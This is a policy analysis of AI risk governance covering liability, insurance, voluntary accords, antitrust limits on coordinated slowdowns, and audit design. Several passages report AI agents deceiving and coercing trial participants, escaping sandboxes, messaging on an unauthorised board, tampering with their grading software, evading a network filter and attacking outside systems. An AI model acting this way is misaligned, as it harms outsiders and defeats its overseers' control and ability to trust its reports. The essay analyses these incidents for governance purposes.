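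For the invented developer, *y* is $500 billion and *h* is $5 trillion, so even full liability would leave the value of waiting at $1 billion. The developer also has no financial reason to make a catastrophe smaller. At a 0.3% risk, a safeguard that halved the damage to $2.5 trillion without making the catastrophe less likely would save society $7.5 billion on average but save the shareholders nothing.

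Liability can still cover some very large disasters. According to *AI Governance through Markets*, the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill cost BP $65 billion in clean-up and legal settlements, and the company's market value fell by $105 billion, or 55%. Those figures imply that BP had been worth about $190 billion, so it could pay.

A negligence rule could give the developer somewhat more reason to wait than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing even if an accident happens. If a court counted the delay as part of reasonable care, waiting would save the developer its whole expected loss of $1.5 billion from an early release, compared with $1 billion under strict liability. Even the larger saving is well below the $5 billion cost of waiting. The developer would have to be worth about $1.7 trillion before it chose to wait, rather than the $2.5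 trillion required under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan gives an example with smaller numbers, in which a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion in damage and can choose among three safety regimes.

| Safety regime | Cost | Remaining risk | Cost plus expected harm to society | Cost plus expected loss to the developer under strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
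| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

Society would prefer the comprehensive regime, but under strict liability the developer chooses the basic one. Under negligence, the developer would choose the advanced regime if that were enough to satisfy a court, because it would then pay $50 million and owe no damages. Ramakrishnan's figures show that negligence would not lead the developer to adopt the comprehensive regime, although he says it gives a significant incentive to do so. That regime costs $200 million whatever the court decides, while the basic one has a total expected cost of $60 million.

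A company that has caused a ruinous accident may become even more reckless while the case goes through the courts, because it has little left to lose and another gamble might earn enough to keep it in business. Ramakrishnan points out that for an AI developer, the obvious gamble would be to race even faster.

### Charging for near misses

Weil accepts that a court cannot collect damages after a large enough catastrophe. He proposes collecting them earlier, when a system causes a smaller harm in a way that suggests it could easily have been much worse. The court would add *punitive damages*, a sum on top of the victims' compensation, to reflect the catastrophe the developer risked.

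In his example, a company asks an AI system to run a clinical trial for a risky drug. The system has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. That risk has an expected cost of $2 billion, which is split among the participants, so each receives another $20 million.

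This could change the invented developer's decision. Suppose a near miss is certain to follow the release, and the court charges the developer for the full expected cost of the catastrophe it risked. The developer would pay $15 billion if it released the model immediately and $5 billion if it waited. Waiting would save it more than the delay costs, and it could afford either award.

If near misses are less common, the awards have to be larger to have the same effect. If one release in ten leads to a near miss, the award for an early release has to be $150 billion, which the developer could still pay. If only one in fifty does, the award rises to $750 billion, and the developer is judgment-proof again. Weil concedes in the comments on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, his summary of the proposal, that the proposal would work poorly if developers expected near misses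 to be rare. A system that hid its intentions until it could do enormous harm might not cause any smaller harm first that someone could sue over.

Companies might also learn to prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. A developer could train its agents to avoid the small deceptions that lead to lawsuits without fixing the underlying problem. Weil responds that courts should award these damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also make the catastrophe less likely. A jury would need considerable technical help to decide that.

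The court would also have to estimate the risk. The developer's incentive to wait comes entirely from the difference between the two awards, so the proposal fails if a jury can't distinguish a 0.3% risk from a 0.1% risk. Weil replies that a regulator deciding how strict to be needs the same estimate, and needs it before anything has gone wrong. A jury would at least know how the system failed. This is a fair reply, but a regulator can sometimes require a precaution that is plainly worth taking without quantifying the risk of catastrophe.

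Existing law is a long way from what Weil wants. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and hesitate to award a large multiple of the compensation. In the clinical trial, the multiple is 200. Courts also have no precedent for calculating damages from a harm that never happened. State judges could change these rules, but Weil thinks legislators are more likely to.

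Weil would combine near-miss damages with strict liability, which is where he and Ramakrishnan disagree most. Weil argues that a negligence case requires the plaintiff to name a precaution the developer should have taken, and that courts don't accept not building the system as one. Ramakrishnan replies that courts can, because drug companies already breach their duty of care if they sell a drug they should know is too harmful for anyone to use. He also worries that strict liability would discourage developers from releasing models that help outsiders more than they harm them, such as a hacking tool that is more useful to defenders than to criminals. Weil would subsidise those benefits directly and still charge developers for the harm.

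Neither rule covers every external cost. If one company publishes a model, Chinese developers learn from it, and OpenAI responds by rushing out a dangerous system, no court would hold the first company responsible. Competitive pressure of this kind is the main danger in the race models, and Weil agrees that tort law can't address it.

### The case for relying on existing law

The Trump administration holds that officials should enforce existing laws. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies. It concerns potentially unfair or deceptive practices and risks to consumers, and will probably force executives to testify and companies to produce documents, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Ferguson has warned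 that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out.

He also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials that Trump announced on 4 October. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due at the start of February 2027. Its task includes considering whether and how existing liability laws can hold AI companies accountable. The administration has therefore not yet established that existing law is enough.

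One advantage of using existing law is that it needs no votes in Congress. Another is that an agency that can demand internal records can learn more about AI companies than their customers can. State attorneys general, the Securities and Exchange Commission and private plaintiffs are also pursuing these companies.

But the FTC's investigation followed a series of break-ins by AI agents, including one in July at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. That incident may be an example of what Weil means by a near miss, and courts have no established way under current law to make a developer pay for the larger disaster it might have foreshadowed. Consumer protection law is also poorly suited to this kind of danger. A developer that openly admitted to a 0.3% risk of catastrophe would not be deceiving anyone. An unfairness claim might have a better chance, but a company can't pay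 more in fines or damages than it has.

Some opponents of new regulation don't want to rely on existing tort law either. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar, considers relying on it premature while standards for AI are still forming. He supports a federal moratorium on state AI rules because he thinks differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) disputes his argument. If Congress accepted Frazier's view without writing federal liability rules, AI developers would face less legal pressure, and market governance would depend more on competition and reputation.

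### What insurance could add

In principle, insurance solves the judgment-proof problem, because an insurer can promise to pay more than the developer owns and collects its premium before anything goes wrong. Suppose a policy covered the whole $5 trillion, and the insurer charged what it expected to pay out and added nothing for costs or profit. The premium would be $15 billion for an immediate release and $5 billion after the delay, so the developer would wait.

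A policy that pays at most $50 billion gives the developer almost no extra reason to wait. Waiting cuts the premium from $150 million to $50 million, a saving of only $100 million. It also makes the developer less likely to lose its own value in a catastrophe, which brings the total benefit of waiting to $1.1 billion. The cover would have to reach $2 trillion before the developer chose to wait, and Weil doubts that any plausible policy could cover losses large enough to bankrupt the leading companies.

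The developer also would not buy full cover voluntarily. Shavell explains that a company with few assets relative to the harm it might cause would be paying mostly to protect other people. For the hypothetical developer, $13.5 billion of the $15 billion premium would cover losses it would never bear if uninsured.

The law could require companies to buy insurance, but Shavell shows that this can backfire. If insurers can observe how careful a company is, they charge careful companies less, and requiring full coverage leads to the right amount of care. If they can't, the premium doesn't depend on care, so a fully insured company has no reason to be careful. The hypothetical developer would have paid up to $1 billion for the delay when its own $500 billion was at risk, but with full coverage at a fixed premium, it would pay nothing to delay.

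Whether insurance improves safety therefore depends on what an insurer can see. *AI Governance through Markets*, by Philip Moreira Tomei, Rupal Jain and Matija Franklin, takes an optimistic view. It describes how owners of commercial buildings installed new roofs and made other improvements after premiums rose, and how cyber insurers charge more or refuse cover when a company's security is weak. An insurer can inspect a roof or check whether a company has installed standard security software, but it is much harder to inspect a model for a tendency that its own developer may not have found.

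AI also makes it harder for insurers to spread their losses. Office fires usually happen independently, so an insurer with many customers can predict its claims fairly well. But thousands of businesses may depend on the same AI model, and a single fault could make all of them claim at once. *AI Governance through Markets* acknowledges this problem, along with the opacity of AI systems and uncertainty about how courts will apply tort law. It concludes that a robust insurance market still needs regulatory, legal and scientific innovations.

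For now, much of the insurance relevant to AI comes from policies written for other purposes. A faulty AI tool may lead to a claim under a policy for technology errors, cyberattacks, professional mistakes or discrimination against employees. Some insurers have started to sell specialist AI cover. To keep their sales up, some AI suppliers have offered customers unlimited *indemnities*, which are promises to pay the customer's losses. These arrangements mostly protect the businesses that sell or use AI, and a supplier can't pay out more than it has. Insurers can exclude dangers they can't price, and a catastrophic failure of a frontier model is an obvious candidate for exclusion.

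Catastrophe bonds could provide more money. An insurer sells the bond to investors, who earn interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. This spreads the loss across the capital markets. But the contract has to define the disaster in advance, and the payment may not match the actual damage. *AI Governance through Markets* gives the CrowdStrike incident, a worldwide computer failure in 2024, as an example of that mismatch. Defining the disaster would be even harder for a kind that has never happened.

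Tomei, Jain and Franklin don't claim that market forces alone can protect the public. Their argument is strongest for the risks a business runs when it adopts AI. They value an investment as

*E*(*X*) − *λσ*(*X*),

where *E*(*X*) is the expected return, *σ*(*X*) measures how uncertain the return is, and *λ* is the investor's dislike of uncertainty. Better information about AI risks would improve this calculation. But the return is the investor's own, and the paper notes that it leaves out harm to other people unless someone explicitly adds it. An investor could use the formula perfectly and still fund the invented developer's early release.

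### The nuclear precedent

The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power, where an accident could cost more than any operator could pay. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each operator buys private insurance for the first part of the damage, and all the operators contribute to a shared pool for the next part. The law caps their total liability, and victims bear any loss above the cap unless Congress compensates them with taxpayers' money.

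Suppose the invented developer and four rivals set up a similar scheme, in which each must contribute $10 billion after a catastrophe at any of them. The pool would hold $50 billion, or 1% of the damage, and the public would bear the other $4.95 trillion. Each company would have a financial reason to watch the others, since it would help pay for their accidents. But the legal cap would protect the developer's remaining $490 billion from lawsuits. Waiting would then save it only $20 million in expected damages, compared with $1 billion if it had no insurance and no cap.

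Price-Anderson guarantees victims some money but weakens the incentive to prevent accidents. In the nuclear industry, safety regulation supplies much of that incentive, so the scheme is a precedent for combining insurance with state oversight, not for replacing that oversight.

Weil rejects the nuclear model for AI. He argues that regulators know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody yet knows what rules would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe, so developers should bear the largest risks themselves or through insurers. He also blames nuclear regulation for almost entirely stifling the industry's growth. His objection to the liability cap is convincing, because the cap removes part of an incentive that is already too weak. But removing the cap would only restore the $1 billion incentive, which is not enough to make the developer wait.

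### Where cover would have to be compulsory

Insurers can cover wrong answers, leaks of client data and small accidents with AI agents because these happen often enough for insurers to learn from them. Business customers can demand this cover in their contracts, so the state needn't require it.

Cyberattacks on outsiders are partly insurable, but the victims have no contract with the developer, so they can't demand any terms. A developer worth $500 billion could pay for the damage from most attacks itself, but a start-up worth $50 million could not. Compulsory insurance would therefore help most with start-ups, provided that insurers could check their safeguards.

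There are alternatives to insurance for companies that can't pay damages. The state could require a minimum level of assets, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, warns that this may exclude some companies that should be allowed to operate. For example, a chemical plant might be able to pay the $100,000 that its accidents cost on average, but not have $2 million in reserve for the worst one. Courts could also make a parent company or major shareholder liable, which would help if that owner had more money than the company and some control over safety.

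Full private cover for the largest catastrophes is unrealistic. Weil would require developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase, and would forbid them to deploy a model if they could neither afford a policy nor raise enough capital to insure themselves. He thinks an insurer would decide more cautiously than the developer. But a legislator would have to choose the amount of cover. If the law required $50 billion, the hypothetical developer could buy it for $150 million and release its model immediately. If the law required $5 trillion and nobody would sell the policy, the requirement would amount to a ban, and insurers rather than public officials would decide when to lift it.

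## Checking how far AI companies restrain themselves

A developer that stands to lose too little in court, and that no insurer will fully cover, may still promise to be careful. It may want to keep employees who worry about the technology, or to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary. A legislator who is thinking of accepting the promise in place of a law needs to know whether the company would keep it when keeping it is expensive. Five questions help:

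- *Can anyone measure it?* An outsider can tell whether a company tested a model for 30 days, but not whether it tested the model "thoroughly".
- *Does it have a date?* A company can put off an undated promise for years without breaking it.
- *Who checks?* If only the company does, it can keep a breach to itself.
- *What does a breach cost?* The answer may be a large fine, or only an embarrassing week.
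- *What happens if a rival defects?* Some promises hold regardless, while others lapse once a competitor gets ahead.

For the hypothetical developer, waiting costs $5 billion and is worth $1 billion to its shareholders. It would therefore keep a promise to wait only if breaking the promise cost it at least another $4 billion. That is 0.8% of the company's value, so a fairly small loss of trust could hold the developer to its promise where courts and insurers can't. But the developer must also expect to be caught. If outsiders would discover only one breach in four, the loss would have to be $16 billion, or 3.2% of the company's value.

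### The White House Accord, line by line

The leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI (also called SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of the short text, which commits each company to four "layers of controls and audits". On 3 December the White House and the companies agreed on dates for these layers, according to CNA.

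| Commitment | Can anyone measure it? | Date | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Robust" controls that monitor models for dangers such as cyberattacks and chemical threats, and keep them from hacking | A break-in is a clear failure, but "robust" is a matter of opinion | Announce a process by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | The internal team and the external auditor |
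| An internal team that makes sure the controls work | Yes, if the question is only whether the team exists | 31 December 2026 | The board committee |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | Yes, the company has either hired one or not | 31 December 2026 | The board committee |
| An independent committee of the board | Yes, it has either met or not | The companies "will aim to" have it meet by 31 January 2027 | The company itself |
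| Meetings between the companies to set standards | Hardly | None set on 3 December | The companies themselves |

The dates are an improvement. Until December, a signatory could have put off hiring an auditor indefinitely without breaking its word, but from 1 January a journalist can ask each of the six companies for its auditor's name. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a Semafor report saying that the December meeting "adds heft" to the agreement. The promise about board committees is weaker, because a company that aims to hold a meeting and fails has still kept its promise.

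The auditor assesses only whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a developer sets an alarm to go off only at an extreme level of danger, and it does, the control has worked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord establishes no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Even an auditor with no reason to please its client could therefore approve a weak standard.

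Gold and Talcott (2026) noted in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* that questions about enforcement arose before the White House had released the accord's text. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, so a breach carries no penalty of its own, though existing law might provide one. If a company falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor, the Federal Trade Commission could treat that as deception. A plaintiff might also cite the accord as evidence of what reasonable care requires. Both arguments would be easier to make about a missing auditor than about controls that proved not to be robust.

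The accord also does not deal with rivals. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. The signatories say they are committed whether or not the law requires these steps, so if one defected, the others would not be formally released. They may well keep this commitment, because an auditor and a committee cost little compared with a frontier model and need not delay its release.

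That is also the accord's main limitation. Companies that follow it must fix the problems they identify, but not necessarily before release. The invented developer could comply fully and still release its model immediately. Its controls would produce the 0.3% estimate, its auditor would confirm that the monitoring worked, and its board committee would read the report and choose the option that leaves shareholders $4 billion better off.

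The United States tried something similar in July 2023, when seven companies made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, some of which called for outside oversight. O'Brien and Miller reported at the time that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The Trump accord is more specific about who inside each company is responsible, but less definite about legislation. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) records that the Biden administration announced the 2023 commitments together with its intention to pursue bipartisan legislation. The 2026 accord says only that "it may make sense" to turn its steps into law as the technology evolves.

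### What companies have given up

Developers also held back in 2026 in ways that the accord would not have required. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release because of its hacking abilities. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It also slowed its wider development work and paused work on its next model, Astra, according to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the training pause lasted two weeks and that the company's largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks.

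OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot. At the end of that month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

The companies probably lost sales and time by making these decisions. No law required them to, and rivals could have used the delay to get ahead, so the decisions are evidence against the view that competition makes restraint impossible. Executives may have acted out of conscience, or out of fear that another incident would bring legislation.

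The shelved model is weaker evidence of self-restraint than it first appears, though, because OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and business customers would have noticed. Mythos is better evidence, because many customers would have liked a model that was good at finding security flaws, while the danger fell largely on outsiders. However, the federal export-control directive in June meant that access to Mythos was not entirely Anthropic's choice.

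The pauses also do poorly on the five questions. OpenAI began its summer pause after the harm and decided for itself when to start again. It said in September that it would resume training when it was confident in its additional safeguards, but nobody outside the company can measure that confidence. By December, UK AISI had tested a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The new safeguards may have been adequate, but the public has to take the company's word for them.

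### A pledge withdrawn and a series of break-ins

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to promise that the company would pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards for a model, one of the most demanding commitments in the industry. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company now publishes roadmaps and risk reports instead, which give outsiders more information but do not commit it to pausing.

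The change has a reasonable defence. In Gan's model, a lab that slows down alone may not slow its rivals. A company that believes this might prefer an honest conditional promise to an unconditional one that it would eventually break. But a developer is least likely to have a significant lead when the race is close, which is also when the pressure to skip precautions is greatest. The condition therefore removes the promise when it would do the most good. The episode also shows that a company can rewrite its own policy without anyone else's permission, which weakens any such policy.

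The break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. About 1,200 agents escaped their *sandboxes*, the isolated environments meant to contain them. Roughly 95% of them ran an unreleased research model. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board and tried to tamper with the software grading them. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face's systems. Holland & Knight describe this as the first verifiable case of a major AI company losing control of its own model during a structured evaluation.

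The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI did not establish until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the company's technical report on the incident. A promise to report incidents would not have helped that week, because OpenAI did not yet know it had one to report.

Other companies have had similar failures. Mascellino writes that Anthropic has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has disclosed a testing incident. But companies that run more tests have more chances to fail, and a company that discloses its failures can look worse than one that doesn't.

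These incidents happened during testing, so a company's promise to release its models carefully would not have prevented them. The victims were also not customers, who might have demanded better containment.

According to Basu, the *New York Times* reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is accurate, warning executives of a danger did not get them to act on it. The accord relies on much the same process, in which an internal team reports upwards, although it adds an outside auditor and directors who are supposed to be independent of management.

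### Whether customers and investors punished them

If reputation enforces these promises, the incidents should have hurt the companies' business. OpenAI's annualised revenue was over $20 billion in 2025. The Business Times put it above $40 billion in a report of 13 August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, and Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion on 29 September. Reuters reported a figure of more than $65 billion for Anthropic at the end of July, about when the company disclosed its first break-ins. That is too early to show any effect of the disclosure, and there is no later figure to compare it with.

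Investors do not seem to have pulled out. A funding round in March valued OpenAI at $852 billion. Basu notes that by the end of September it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation of more than $2 trillion while warning investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The two higher figures are the companies' targets rather than valuations investors have paid, but neither company appears to have expected a discount.

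None of this can show whether the incidents cost the companies anything, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra in early September, and a new flagship model could easily hide the loss of some customers. If revenue would otherwise have reached $75 billion, the incidents cost OpenAI $5 billion a year, even though the published figures show rapid growth. Annualised revenue also scales a short period's sales up to a full year, and it includes contracts that customers signed before July. Customers who wanted to leave had few obviously safer alternatives, since several leading developers had disclosed similar failures. Some may even have taken the break-ins as proof of how capable the agents were.

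The problem is worse for small penalties. Losing 0.8% of its value would be enough to make the hypothetical developer keep its promise, but a loss that small would be too small to detect in figures like these. The figures therefore don't rule out a market penalty. But a penalty deters a company only if its managers expect it, and managers who saw OpenAI's revenue rise after its agents attacked another company would have little reason to expect a large one.

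Altman said that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is one sign that he sees a conflict between investors and caution. But OpenAI was seeking private money at the same time, so the delay did not cut it off from investors.

### What the compliance studies found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores 16 companies on how well their public conduct matched the 2023 commitments. OpenAI did best, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' trained parameters from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The researchers could count only what companies disclosed, so a legislator can't tell from a zero whether a company broke its commitment or kept its security measures secret.

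At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies made a stronger promise. They agreed to publish safety frameworks that set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Twelve companies went on to publish frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored them against 65 criteria based on risk management in other dangerous industries, and the scores ranged from 8% to 35%. These scores measure the quality of the frameworks, not whether companies followed them. Publishing a framework is easy to verify, and most of the leading developers did it. Anthropic's later decision to make pausing conditional on its lead over competitors is hard to reconcile with the promise to stop, and no other signatory or government had a legal means of holding the company to that promise.

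The Future of Life Institute also has a panel of outside experts grade companies' safety practices for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind received a C, and the other five companies received a D or lower. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The Institute campaigns for regulation, so it has an interest in the result. But a scorecard that ranks competitors can also help markets, because customers and employees can see which company is more careful.

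The two top-ranked companies both later disclosed break-ins by their agents in 2026. This suggests that a good grade for published policies is poor evidence that a company's containment will hold. The grades may still be right, since a lower-ranked company might have had worse incidents or failed to notice them.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

No company wants to be the only one to slow down, as an opinion article in the Financial Express observes, but they could all promise to slow down together. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, on 12 September 2026. He argued that AI systems were speeding up the development of their successors faster than safety research could keep up, and cited the attack on Hugging Face as a sign that existing safeguards were not enough. Holland & Knight set out his proposal in three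 steps:

1. Each company lets independent evaluators work inside it, with access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits. They might, for example, require a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain rate to pass further tests before development continues. They might also limit computing power or the use of AI to improve AI.
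3. Governments extend the limits to non-democratic countries, with inspections.

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed variations on the idea within hours. But agreeing on common limits could be illegal. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and suggested government mediation or waivers of antitrust restrictions.

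Antitrust law exists because rivals can make more money by agreeing to compete less. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge some agreements under the *rule of reason*, weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. Others are illegal *per se*, meaning that the court does not consider their benefits. These include price fixing and bare agreements between competitors to produce less. A promise by several developers to release fewer or less capable models could look like an agreement to produce less. If a court saw it that way, the law firm Holland & Knight thinks even a compelling safety justification would be unlikely to save it.

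How companies design an agreement therefore matters a great deal. They face much less legal risk if they jointly invest in safety research and then each set their own timetable than if they jointly decide to slow down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter even joint testing and the sharing of safety information, which could benefit the public. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated pause earlier in the year, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) warned that antitrust law might prevent it.

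Many proposals lie between joint research and a pause. Suppose five developers build a shared test for dangerous capabilities and agree not to release a model before running the test on it. Courts can permit a restriction that is subordinate to a legitimate collaboration and reasonably necessary for it, so the short delay might be lawful. An agreement to train smaller models, with no joint project, would be much harder to defend on this ground. Companies can't be sure which agreements a court would allow, partly because federal agencies withdrew their guidance on collaboration between competitors in December 2024.

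Four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, alleging that they agreed to slow AI development. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one (Stan, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, 2026). The alleged victims are paying subscribers, who might have received better models sooner (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, 2026). Executives who publicly favour the same policy have not necessarily agreed to carry it out. Still, the suit may make them more reluctant to say that they would slow down if others did, and a cautious rival needs that assurance. Crowell & Moring think that even the White House accord's regular meetings on standards could raise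 antitrust concerns.

One modest remedy, suggested in a Lawfare article, is for the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission to issue guidance saying they will judge good-faith safety research under the rule of reason. An antitrust waiver for joint limits on development would go further and has met more resistance. Lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies have asked whether it would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia oppose industry-specific exemptions in general, Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for a waiver a ruse, and The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's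 AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect established companies from new ones.

In Gan's model, even a selfish cartel would slow down, so a company that wanted a waiver for profit would ask for much the same thing as one that wanted it for safety. The critics therefore do not have to show that Amodei is insincere. If a public official had to check that the companies delayed only what was dangerous, the arrangement would no longer be self-restraint.

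A waiver would also only allow companies to cooperate, not compel them to, and one developer that preferred to keep racing could be enough to break the agreement. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative, Amodei writes that regulating all US frontier companies is the most effective way to pace development, because it covers those that won't cooperate voluntarily. Regulation would also largely avoid the antitrust problem, since companies that each obey a statute have not made an agreement with one another.

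The drawback is that political institutions move slowly. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares them to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. But a waiver might not arrive any sooner. Federal agencies can promise not to sue, but consumers and state attorneys general still could, and a dependable exemption would probably also need an act of Congress.

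## Deciding when private auditors can be trusted

Legislators can order companies to hire outside auditors much sooner than they can build a government department able to inspect frontier models. This makes private audits attractive both to defenders of markets, who like the competition between auditors, and to supporters of state limits, who like the outside check. But a company that chooses and pays its own auditor can pick one that won't inspect its models thoroughly.

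How much this matters depends on who picks and pays the auditor, and whether the auditor works inside the company's systems or sees only the documents the company prepares. It also depends on whether the audit report stops at the board or goes to an official who can act on it, and whether anyone checks the auditor. The White House accord leaves almost all of these choices to the companies. The best evidence that the choices matter comes from factories in India.

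### An experiment with pollution auditors

In 1995, farmers in the Indian state of Gujarat went to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). In response, the state's High Court required the plants most likely to pollute to have an outside audit every year. Each plant hired an auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its air and water pollution and reported to the state regulator.

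An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke an auditor's certificate for a false report. Despite these strict-looking rules, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit on average, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 plants that they judged subject to the audit rule in two industrial regions. They put about half, chosen at random, under a reformed system for two years and left the others under the old one. The reform had four parts:

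- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits *backchecks*.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

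Towards the end, the same colleges also tested a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Almost three quarters of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, where they would look compliant without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed compliance.

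The reform cut these false reports by about 80%. More honest auditors entering the system can't explain the whole drop, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them. Some false reporting remained. Under the reform, 39% of particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants in the reformed system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by the economists' research network, reports a 28% reduction in both air and water pollution, but the original paper finds a clear fall only in water pollution. The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose.

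The dirtiest plants made nearly all the pollution cuts, probably because the regulator was far more likely to act against them. It threatened to close a plant or cut off its electricity in over 70% of cases where the plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold, but in under 10% where the excess was less than half the limit. Honest reports changed plants' behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them. An AI audit law that produces accurate reports for an official with no power to act on them may therefore do little for safety.

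### Why rechecking alone is not enough

Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each part of the reform separately. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they did not randomise its timing. They argue that the parts depend on one another.

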